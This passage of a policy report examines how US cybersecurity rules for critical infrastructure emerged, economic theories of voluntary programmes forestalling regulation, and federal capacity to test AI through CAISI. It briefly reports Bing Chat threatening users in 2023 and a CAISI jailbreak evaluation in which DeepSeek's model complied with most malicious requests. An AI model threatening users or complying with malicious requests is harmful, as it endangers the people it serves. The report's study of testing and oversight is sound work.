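The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on March 15, 2022. Companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. If a company does not report, CISA can request information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the attorney general.

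None of this is in force. The act gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA published the proposal in April 2024 and missed the final deadline in October 2025. It reopened the consultation in 2026, but a lapse in DHS funding that spring delayed the meetings until June. In July, CISA expected to finish the rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10. Under CISA's general powers, only federal civilian agencies have to report to it, and it has just expanded the form that everyone else may use voluntarily.

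The main dispute is over scope. The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations at an estimated cost to industry of $1.4 billion over 11 years. That averages roughly $4,400 each, against more than $7 million each over ten years under TSA's proposal. But many companies would have to learn whether the rule covered them and how it fitted with the reports they already file. CISA proposed to excuse companies that send a "substantially similar" report to another regulator, but critics said it had defined the term so narrowly that few would qualify. Fein, Skeath and Leslie expect the June meetings to influence the final text (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). In its national cyber strategy of March 2026, the administration promised to align the rule with "industry preferences to reduce regulatory burden".

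CIRCIA set a deadline but no default rule to take effect if CISA missed it, so no one faced consequences when it did. Companies that dislike the proposal gain from each month of delay, much as utilities did with coal ash.

### The sectors side by side

| Sector | Voluntary stage | Crisis | Federal authority when it struck | Industry position | Who is bound now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1968 to 2007 | 2003 blackout | None over reliability standards | In favour of enforceable standards from the late 1990s | Owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid |
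| Pipelines | TSA guidelines from 2011 to 2021 | Colonial attack, 2021 | Broad, including emergency powers | Against rules at first, then for "reasonable" ones | Operators that TSA designates as critical |
| Water | Still voluntary, apart from self-assessment | Oldsmar 2021, Aliquippa 2023, attacks in 2026 | Inspections, with a disputed reach | Against EPA's plan; one main association wants a sector-led body | Utilities serving over 3,300 people, which must assess and plan |
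| Consumer privacy | Since the 1990s, with no general federal law | Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Unfair and deceptive practices | For a federal law that would replace state laws, since about 2018 | Children's sites, some sectors such as health, and many companies in at least 19 states |
| Incident reporting | Since 2015 | SolarWinds 2020, Colonial 2021 | Only in some sectors | For a narrower rule | Federal civilian agencies, until CIRCIA's rule takes effect |

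### Do crises make rules?

The common claim that Congress regulates only after a disaster looks too simple given the full histories of electricity and pipeline regulation, although blackouts and the Colonial attack seem to support it.

Many crises led to no binding rule. The blackouts of 1965, 1977 and 1996 produced an industry council, a study and two expert panels. Congress passed no general privacy law after hackers stole the records of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau, in 2017. Attacks on water utilities have so far led only to bills and a partnership. Some rules came without a crisis. Congress protected children's data in 1998, acting on a survey and a specific request, and the health privacy rule was issued because Congress missed its own deadline to pass a law.

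The response to a crisis depended heavily on whether officials already had legal authority or a legislative proposal. TSA could bind pipeline operators in 20 days because a statute authorized it to, and FERC approved a substation standard 19 months after the Metcalf shooting. No agency could enforce electric reliability standards in 2003, but Congress had a provision that the industry supported, and the standards became enforceable less than four years after that year's blackout. For water, EPA's power over cybersecurity was doubtful and Congress had not settled on a bill.

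Standing authority is not enough to produce binding rules, and an agency given powers after one disaster may not use them until another. Congress created TSA two months after September 11, but the agency did not use its powers on pipeline cybersecurity until the Colonial Pipeline attack 20 years later. Before then, its handful of pipeline staff could hardly have written and enforced a rule even if its leaders had wanted one.

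The severity of the crisis explains only part of the difference between sectors. Fifty million people lost power in 2003, and Colonial caused petrol shortages that millions of drivers noticed, whereas nobody fell ill at Oldsmar or Aliquippa. A poisoned water supply would probably bring a federal rule of some kind. But the Colonial attack led to binding duties for pipelines in three weeks, while other infrastructure still has no general reporting duty more than five years later. Severity does not explain that gap, because both outcomes followed the same attack. TSA had the legal power to bind pipeline companies and a list of them, while CISA needed a statute and then a rule defining which of several hundred thousand organisations it covered.

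The difference in size also complicates the comparison, because a rule for about a hundred known companies is much easier to write than one for 316,000. But size seems to be only part of the answer, since TSA has still not finished its own permanent rule, which would cover fewer than 300 operators. The emergency directives may have reduced the pressure to finish it, because they already bind the most important pipelines. Once the queues for petrol had gone, the permanent rule had to go through the ordinary process of consultations and cost estimates, and through changes of administration.

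The Coast Guard finished a rule without a comparable disaster in US ports. The closest was a 2017 malware attack on the shipping company Maersk, which disrupted its Los Angeles terminal. In 2018 Congress amended a 2002 port security law to cover cybersecurity. The Coast Guard issued guidance, then published a binding rule in January 2025 that took effect that July. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule applies only to vessels and facilities that already needed a security plan. The Coast Guard already had the staff, legal power and routine to approve those plans, so it could add cybersecurity to what it checked. The Colonial Pipeline attack probably helped too, since the Congressional Research Service credits it with speeding up regulation at several agencies.

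The evidence from these four sectors suggests that a crisis mostly determines when a binding rule arrives, and that its adoption depends more on whether an agency has the power to act or legislators have a draft that the main parties can accept. Four sectors are a small sample, and both conditions depend partly on industry opinion. Legislators had an acceptable draft on electricity, for example, because utilities had already concluded that voluntary standards no longer worked for them.

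### What the guidance contributed to the rules

Electricity is the strongest case of guidance becoming law. NERC rewrote its voluntary policies as formal standards in 2005, before it could enforce them, and most became mandatory in 2007. Its cybersecurity rules similarly began as a temporary standard, adopted in August 2003, the month of the blackout. Four decades of practice had given utilities a shared vocabulary and people who knew how to write standards.

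But the standards also kept drafting habits from the voluntary system. FERC approved 83 of them, ordered changes to 56 of those, and left another 24 pending because they lacked necessary information. A requirement that works as advice between engineers may be too vague for an inspector to tell whether a company broke it.

TSA's guidelines contributed less text but were still useful. The first directive required operators to measure themselves against the cybersecurity section, which had been advisory, and report where they fell short. It cited the April 2021 edition, published a month before the attack. The directive bound only the operators TSA had designated as critical, and TSA drew on a 2007 mandate to review the 100 most critical pipeline operators. Without that earlier work, TSA would have had to decide whom to regulate in the middle of an emergency. The more detailed second directive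 went well beyond the guidelines, and the proposed permanent rule is organised around the Cybersecurity Framework and a set of goals from CISA. GAO reports that TSA says the proposal also builds on the directives, so operators' complaints about the 2021 version have probably influenced the text more than the original guidelines have.

In privacy, the FTC's 1998 report described practices that Congress then wrote into the children's law almost point by point, including notice to parents, consent, access and security. The law also let industry groups submit guidelines for FTC approval, and a company that followed approved guidelines counted as complying. The 2012 principles had much less influence. State laws share some of their ideas, such as a right to see one's data, but California took its text from the ballot campaign, and many later states borrowed terms from European law.

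Water guidance has had little chance to contribute to regulation, because no federal rule exists that could incorporate it. EPA published a checklist for the 2023 inspections, and utilities can still use it voluntarily. The 2018 assessments could have shown legislators which weaknesses were most common and what they would cost to fix, but the utilities keep the results. If Congress passes either of the current bills, whoever writes the standards will have to collect much of that information again.

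## Why voluntary action may forestall regulation or prepare for it

Electric utilities eventually asked Congress to make their voluntary standards mandatory, whereas pipeline operators pointed to theirs as a reason not to regulate. Researchers have theories that fit both responses. Companies may accept modest duties to lower the chance of a stricter law, which is called forestalling. Voluntary work may instead prepare for a law by giving officials something to build on and some companies a reason to want one.

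### How forestalling works

The argument that forestalling harms the public has four steps:

1. Companies think a costly rule is possible.
2. A voluntary programme would make the rule less likely.
3. The programme costs them less than they expect to save.
4. The public gets less from the programme than it could have expected from holding out for the rule.

Critics of voluntary commitments often argue as if step 4 followed from the others. It doesn't, as some invented numbers show.

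If a rule would cost a company 100 and has a 0.4 chance of passing, the company expects to lose 40. If a voluntary package would cut that chance to 0.1, the expected loss would fall to 10, and the company would gain as long as the package cost it less than 30.

Now suppose the rule would be worth 200 to the public and would replace the package if it passed. Without the package, the public's expected benefit is 0.4 × 200, or 80. A package worth 50 lowers the expected benefit to 65, because the public then has a 0.9 chance of getting 50 and a 0.1 chance of getting 200. A package worth 80 raises it to 92. The public breaks even if the package is worth about 67, a third of the rule's value. A voluntary programme can therefore be much weaker than the law it displaces and still leave the public better off, if the law was unlikely to pass.

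*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models this kind of bargain. A regulator offers a polluter an agreement to cut emissions by some amount. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandatory cut. The polluter will accept any agreement that costs less than the expected cost of the law, and the regulator will accept any that it expects to be better than leaving the matter to the legislature. Because voluntary cuts are cheaper to make and administer, some agreement always suits both sides. A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), found that a more likely law generally leads to deeper voluntary cuts. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the ideal level, but this is not guaranteed.

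In the example, a company facing a 0.8 chance of regulation would pay up to 70 for a package that cut the chance to 0.1. The strongest voluntary programmes should therefore appear when a binding law is close to passing, which is also when the public gives up the most by accepting a voluntary programme instead. Segerson (2018) reviews later work on such threats in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* and notes that several scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation.

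Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, focus on the consumers who would have to campaign for a law. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to campaign. Suppose a campaign would cost 10 and win improvements worth 25, for a net gain of 15. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 16, a campaign would win only another 9, which is less than it costs, so consumers don't campaign. They gain 16 instead of 15, and companies avoid making the remaining improvements.

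The article gives conditions under which everybody gains in this way. It also finds that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, had grown. This is good evidence that companies respond to political pressure, but it does not show that their cuts prevented any laws.

The favorable result also depends on consumers knowing what the voluntary improvements are worth. If they believe the improvements are worth 16 when the true figure is 4, they don't press for regulation and end up worse off. That seems a serious problem for frontier AI, because outsiders can rarely check what a company's safety measures achieve.

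A programme can also do harm by postponing a rule without defeating it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a 2017 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models companies, activists and a regulator over time. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. When the regulator is active, the option to self-regulate benefits companies and hurts activists.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, explains weak programmes differently. Governments may turn to them when political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. In the example, this would be a rule with a 0.02 chance of passing, which a company would pay almost nothing to forestall. The public would also lose almost nothing by accepting a package. The Cybersecurity Framework looks more like this case, since the Senate had twice blocked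 even a voluntary bill before NIST began writing it.

### The problem of companies that stay out

Most industries have several companies, and each would like the others to pay for the industry's good reputation. Suppose a package costs each company 20, the rule would cost it 100, and one refusal would raise the chance of the rule from 0.1 to 0.15. Refusing adds 5 to that company's expected cost from the rule but saves it 20. If every company reasons this way, none joins. Segerson and Miceli (1997) conclude that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely but need not prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that some companies may still find it worthwhile to meet an industry-wide target while others contribute nothing.

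Trade associations can also make a code a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash observes that they have done so mainly in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. That fits the theory, because those industries have the most to fear from regulation.

### Do voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested step 2 directly. The three Stanford researchers ran experiments with voters, government officials and activists reached through Audubon, a bird conservation group. They measured how far companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected participants' support for government regulation. The work covered six environmental issues, according to a later article, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

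Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict government rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. A company that stays out therefore saves itself money but also makes the programme less persuasive. By this reasoning, it matters politically which developers are missing from an agreement such as the White House accord, which six developers signed in September 2026.

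The results for activists and officials are the most striking, since one might expect them to be harder to satisfy than ordinary voters. But an experiment cannot reproduce a real political fight, in which opponents of a weak programme would spend months pointing out its gaps, and this one measures opinions, not votes. The study makes forestalling plausible as a strategy, and Malhotra's summary for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) presents it as a motive that researchers had neglected. The study does not show how many actual rules voluntary action has prevented.

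### What the chemical industry's programme achieved

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association later created Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public that its members had to adopt. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image.

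King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) is the best-known evaluation of Responsible Care. It followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with those of plants of similar size in the same line of business. Plants whose owners belonged to the program improved more slowly than the others. Companies with worse records were also more likely to join.

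The programme at that time had no outside inspectors and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes. Lenox's 2004 paper describes two problems that can arise in such a programme. Dirty companies gain the most from membership, so they join in greater numbers (adverse selection). Once they have joined, they can relax because nobody checks (moral hazard). In a 2003 comparison of four trade-association programmes, Lenox and Nash found that the threat of expulsion helped keep poor performers from joining.

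Members and non-members differed in many ways, so the 2000 study does not prove that joining caused the slower progress. But a 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants. It found that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have without joining. In a separate paper, the same researchers found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. Accidents destroy equipment and kill employees, so a company bears many of the losses itself, whereas its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Voluntary action probably works better on risks that companies already have reason to reduce.

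Supporters said the early results were out of date because the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the programme's improvement. He concludes that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and to rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

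Responsible Care did not save the industry from regulation in general. A year after it began, Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments, with their long list of toxic pollutants. King and Lenox could evaluate the programme only because a binding law, passed two years after Bhopal, required plants to report their toxic releases to a public inventory.

### How voluntary work could prepare for rules

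The argument that voluntary action prepares for regulation has fewer steps. Voluntary work must produce something useful, lawmakers or regulators must use it, and the resulting rule must be better, earlier or more likely than it would otherwise have been. Supporters usually point to four useful products, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Voluntary frameworks most visibly prepare for regulation by supplying its terms. New York's financial regulator borrowed the Cybersecurity Framework's functions, and FERC began with NERC's standards. Legislators have tried the same with AI. The R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2024) describes a Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that built on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It would have required companies with high-risk systems to certify that they followed federal standards, with possible fines for those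 that did not. Shared terms save drafting time, but they were not enough to get this bill passed.

Food safety offers an example of regulators requiring a method that companies had already tested. In the 1960s Pillsbury, working with NASA, developed a system for keeping astronauts' food free of contamination. Staff identify the points in production where a hazard could enter or survive, such as cooking, then monitor those points and record the results. Other food companies adopted the system voluntarily. In 1993 contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four children, and in 1996 the Department of Agriculture required the system in meat and poultry plants. The Food and Drug Administration had adopted a similar rule for seafood in 1995. The outbreak helps explain the timing of the meat rule, but regulators already had a method that had been in use for three decades.

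The evidence on expert staff is much weaker. Officials who run a voluntary programme must learn something about the industry, as Liu expects, but TSA's pipeline branch at one point had only one employee. Voluntary guidance appeals to governments partly because it is cheap, and a programme that needs few staff won't train many officials.

Voluntary safety measures can also give companies a reason to want a law. A company that has paid for such measures is at a disadvantage against rivals that have not, and a binding rule would remove that disadvantage. In a 2008 model by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò, a company goes beyond the current rules to convince a regulator that stricter ones are affordable, knowing that its competitor would find them more expensive. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) finds that companies sometimes seek stricter health and safety standards for their own products and use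 the scientific information they give regulators to get them.

The chemical industry later behaved much as this theory predicts. After September 11, the association required its members to secure their plants against attack. Members spent billions of dollars doing so, and the association then lobbied for a federal law that would also cover companies outside it. In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants. The association opposed proposals to make plants switch to safer chemicals or processes, which would have gone beyond what its members were already doing. Congress let that power lapse in July 2023.

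An industry can therefore help bring about a law while trying to limit it. Companies that support regulation because they already comply will usually want the law to match their current practice. Such a law brings laggards up to that practice, but if the practice is poor, it may also make it harder for regulators to require more, as the 2018 water law did for EPA.

### Waiting for evidence about AI

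Supporters of voluntary measures often say it is too early to regulate AI because nobody understands the risks well enough. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill on similar grounds.

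Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to requiring a high standard of evidence before any regulation. Industries have used this demand to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence on AI is biased towards finding little harm. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Researchers find it much easier to test a model in a laboratory than to measure its effects on society. Many have also worked for or received money from the companies that regulation would affect. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger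 flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

Their main point depends on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as whether they may release a model with certain abilities. Process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents or pay for outside testing. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive limits, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing information.

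They list 15 such measures, including a government AI institute, whistleblower protection, and a power for courts to compare a company's safety records with those of its peers. By their count in February 2025, the United States fully met one, the institute, and the European Union met nine.

A voluntary system may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Lawyers commonly advise staff not to write down dangers, since a plaintiff can use the document in court. Unless the law requires every developer to keep such records, those that investigate most carefully may face the most liability. This is a strong objection to the idea that voluntary practice will produce the evidence for later rules, since companies are likely to volunteer evidence that makes them look good.

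The history of tobacco does not show that doubts about AI risks are insincere, though, or that any particular AI rule is justified. Casper and colleagues also understate the drawbacks of process rules when they call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". CIRCIA's reporting duty is a process rule, and it is still not in force after years of argument over whom to cover. Deciding whom to cover should be easier for frontier AI, because only a few companies train the largest models. The 2018 water law shows another drawback, because utilities keep the results of the assessments it requires.

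After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling, simulations, deliberate attempts to break a system and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. It recommends more disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

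This is close to what Casper and colleagues want, though the two groups quarrelled earlier. Bommasani and colleagues argued in a 2024 essay that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called the essay's milestones unworkably vague and complained that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies. The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, but it does not make the essay's argument wrong. Both groups now favour rules that bring out information, and they seem to differ mainly on how much proof to demand before restricting what companies can build or release.

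Voluntary testing has already produced some evidence. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that their newest models had reached a higher level of biological risk on the companies' own scales. But press reports suggested that some companies were cutting testing time to release models faster. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers in 2024, found that most published little about how they reduced risks.

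Governments can also agree in advance on how they will respond to evidence. Fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use if-then protocols, which link specified findings to specified actions. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. Such a protocol is a forcing clause triggered by a finding instead of a date. But opponents can spend decades disputing the finding, as they did with mercury from power plants.

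### The case for keeping soft law

Liu, who sees voluntary frameworks as a foundation, calls the 2026 executive order on frontier models a good start but says policy should not stop there. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would be content with something similar, without going further. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2024) urged Congress to rely on flexible standards that companies, officials and other interested groups keep revising together.

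Thierer still wants the law to apply to AI. Existing agencies can already recall dangerous products and act against deception or discrimination, and courts can deal with unforeseen harms. He wants regulators to judge what AI systems do rather than how companies build them. He also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which he regards as a confusing patchwork.

His main evidence is the internet. In the 1990s the Clinton administration and Congress let companies launch online services without asking permission. By 2024, 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American. The comparison is suggestive, but the United States also had a huge domestic market, plentiful investment and leading universities. The same light approach also left the country without a general privacy law, which many people would consider a failure.

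The R Street Institute warns that each attempt to "add teeth" to NIST's framework would make it less like the voluntary process that companies have been willing to support. If companies expect guidance to become law, they will send lawyers to the drafting meetings and share less. The 2014 ban on using what companies told NIST to regulate them addresses this worry, but it also keeps regulators from using some of what the government learned during the voluntary stage.

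However, two parts of Thierer's plan conflict. If Segerson and Miceli are right, companies make serious voluntary commitments because they fear binding rules. Displacing state laws without passing a strong federal one would remove much of that fear and probably weaken voluntary standards.

Thierer and Casper disagree most sharply over process rules, which Casper regards as the lightest useful form of regulation and Thierer as the wrong target. Which of them is right depends largely on the harm. If an AI system gives bad financial advice, courts and agencies can judge the results and the company can correct it. That approach works far less well when the harm is sudden, irreversible or hard to trace to its source.

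### Telling the explanations apart

Voluntary action should forestall regulation most often when a binding law is a real possibility, nearly every company takes part, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the programme achieves. It is more likely to prepare for regulation when the results are public, the programme's text contains tests that a company can fail, and an agency or legislature could adopt that text. Keeping soft law makes most sense if harms are small, reversible and already covered by existing law.

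Some kinds of evidence can help to separate forestalling from preparation in a particular case:

| Evidence | If companies are forestalling a law | If the programme is preparing for one |
|---|---|---|
| Effort over time | They do less once a bill has failed | They keep going after the threat has passed |
| Lobbying | They cite the programme as a reason to reject binding bills | They ask for a law that covers their competitors |
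| Results | They keep results private or publish them in forms nobody can compare | Officials and outsiders receive results they can use |
| Later rules | The text owes little to the programme | The text borrows its definitions or tests |

Companies' behaviour after a bill fails is probably the most informative evidence, because keeping up a programme that no longer has a political purpose costs money. Lobbying is harder to interpret, since a company can endorse regulation in public while lobbying for a weak version. Internal documents would settle many of these questions, but they seldom become public without a lawsuit, which is how most of the tobacco industry's were released.

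## Whether mandates have built the government's ability to assess AI

Voluntary safety work can prepare for regulation only if government officials can use the results. An official who receives a developer's test report must judge whether the tests were sound and may need to repeat them. Since 2019, Congress, President Trump and President Biden have each ordered federal agencies to build their knowledge of AI, and researchers and auditors have checked the outcomes of some of these orders.

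### The parts of governing capacity

A government can have some parts of governing capacity without the others. An agency may employ excellent scientists who have no right to see the systems they are supposed to study, or hold broad powers that nobody on its staff knows how to use. Each part leaves different evidence:

- Expert staff: how many people are in post, which can be far fewer than the agency may hire. The Pentagon's responsible AI division, for example, had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio.
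- Money: what Congress provides each year. Bills often authorise sums that never arrive.
- Legal authority: a statute that lets the agency demand something from a company or forbid it to do something.
- Access to models and records: whether officials can test a model before its release, with its safeguards removed, and whether the developer can refuse.
- Independence: who can change or suppress a finding, and who can dismiss the person in charge.
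- Continuity: whether staff, agreements and data survive a new president.

Statutes and budgets are public, so outsiders can check funding and legal authority fairly easily. Access and independence are harder to observe because they depend on private agreements and on conversations inside government.

### What agencies did with three early mandates

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines three mandates from Trump's first term. A February 2019 executive order aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, and a December 2020 order set principles for the government's own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 was meant to give agencies guidance and expert staff. All three were binding on agencies, but none imposed duties on AI companies.

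The researchers split the three texts into 45 separate requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched the public record for evidence that agencies had carried out each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague. Agencies had verifiably carried out about 27 percent of the requirements and had failed to carry out 16 percent by the deadline. For the other 58 percent, the researchers could not tell. (The article's text counts 11 requirements as carried out, but the percentages fit only if the number is 12.)

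Agencies missed the deadlines for all four of the act's dated requirements. Congress had ordered work on the part of capacity that agencies lacked most, by requiring the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. Agencies did better with the dated tasks in the executive orders, although they finished some of those 16 months late.

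The 2019 order told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans listing their legal authority over AI, the information they already collected from companies and any rules they were considering. This was in effect a mandated study of whether the government could regulate AI under existing law. By November 2022, a year and a half after the deadline, only five of 41 agencies had published a plan. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes and four planned regulatory actions, which shows that an agency could do the work. The Department of Transportation, which regulates the safety of cars and aircraft, published no plan.

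The 41 figure is an estimate because the order did not say clearly which agencies it covered. The researchers asked a member of the committee responsible for deciding this but got no answer. Agencies also had little reason to look hard for regulatory powers, since the White House guidance on the plans urged them to avoid hampering innovation.

The December 2020 order required agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies that it may have covered, 168 had no inventory. Some may not have used AI, but of 49 agencies with known uses, 23 had published nothing. Some inventories also had obvious gaps. The border agency, for example, left out a facial recognition system that it described on its own website.

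Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of experts and committed leaders, made worse by vague orders. That is probably right for the personnel office's tasks and the regulatory plans, but it is less convincing for the inventories. Within months of the researchers releasing their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. They are unlikely to have gained many experts in that time, so they had probably not been paying attention before. The researchers also acknowledge that agencies may have given little weight to an order from a president who was about to leave office.

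### What later reviews found

GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but that 15 of the 20 had given incomplete or inaccurate information. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The White House budget office (OMB) had still not issued the guidance that the 2020 act required by October 2021.

President Biden's October 2023 order gave OMB another 150 days, and OMB issued the guidance on the last day. In September 2024 GAO found that agencies had carried out all 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements that it reviewed. This is a marked change from 2022, though the two results measure different things. GAO's finding shows that agencies can meet deadlines when the White House is monitoring them, but many of the 13 requirements were steps such as setting up a council or a hiring task force, which an agency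 can complete without learning more about AI.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, followed up on the same order in a white paper, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. It examined whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers, published compliance plans and asked for money to carry them out. Stanford HAI describes the record on the earlier mandates as "weak and inconsistent". The white paper appeared in January 2025, the month Trump revoked Biden's order.

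The revocation did less damage here than one might expect. Congress had written the inventories into law in December 2022, so they were still required. In April 2025 OMB replaced its guidance but kept the chief AI officers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new guidance tells agencies to speed up their use of AI while still managing its risks.

The Pentagon's history is less reassuring. The department set up a central AI office in 2018 and replaced it in 2022 with a chief digital and AI officer, who reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 it moved that officer down a level, under the research and engineering chief. GAO found that the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. A January 2026 strategy also changed the meaning of responsible AI, defining it partly as using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

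GAO also plans to hire AI experts and monitor the government's use of AI, according to its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 (Will 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). Experts at GAO would answer to Congress, so a president could not reassign them.

These reviews all deal mainly with how the government manages its own AI. Testing a commercial frontier model for dangerous abilities takes different skills, and CAISI is the main federal body for that work.

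### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during a summit on AI safety in Britain. Two days earlier, Biden had signed the AI order, which required NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced models. No statute created the institute. By February 2024 it had a director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations.

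Funding was a problem from the start. Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) quoted an industry representative who called $10 million "inadequate" and a policy expert who blamed Congress and the White House for neglecting NIST for years. That March, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in a spending act that cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth.

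The institute could not require companies to share their models, so it negotiated for access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested new models from both companies and published the results. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, OpenAI's o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model. The two institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited.

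The government lost much of this groundwork in early 2025. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he also ended developers' duty to report on their largest models. The Commerce Department had proposed making those reports quarterly in September 2024 but had not finished the rule. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the AI Safety Institute, left in February. The Biden White House had counted more than 250 AI specialists hired across government under the order, but federal agencies can easily dismiss people in their first year or two. The new administration dismissed probationary staff throughout the government, including about 70 at NIST. It also proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million for the following year, but Congress declined.

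In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said it would not be a vehicle for regulation. Its new priorities were security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the assessment of foreign models. That September it published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with leading American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center could run these tests without DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the company's models, but it would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model.

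### CAISI in late 2026

The number of agreements has grown. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* adds that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is good access, but it depends on developers continuing to grant it.

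Testing can also lead companies to fix their products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

CAISI's resources are much less impressive. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story run by ABC News, describes CAISI as tiny, reports that staff have left and puts its budget at $10 million a year. Critics called the same figure inadequate in January 2024, before CAISI's predecessor had signed an agreement with any developer. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says that federal salaries top out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay. Even at that salary, $10 million would pay for only 40 people,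 with nothing left for computing.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

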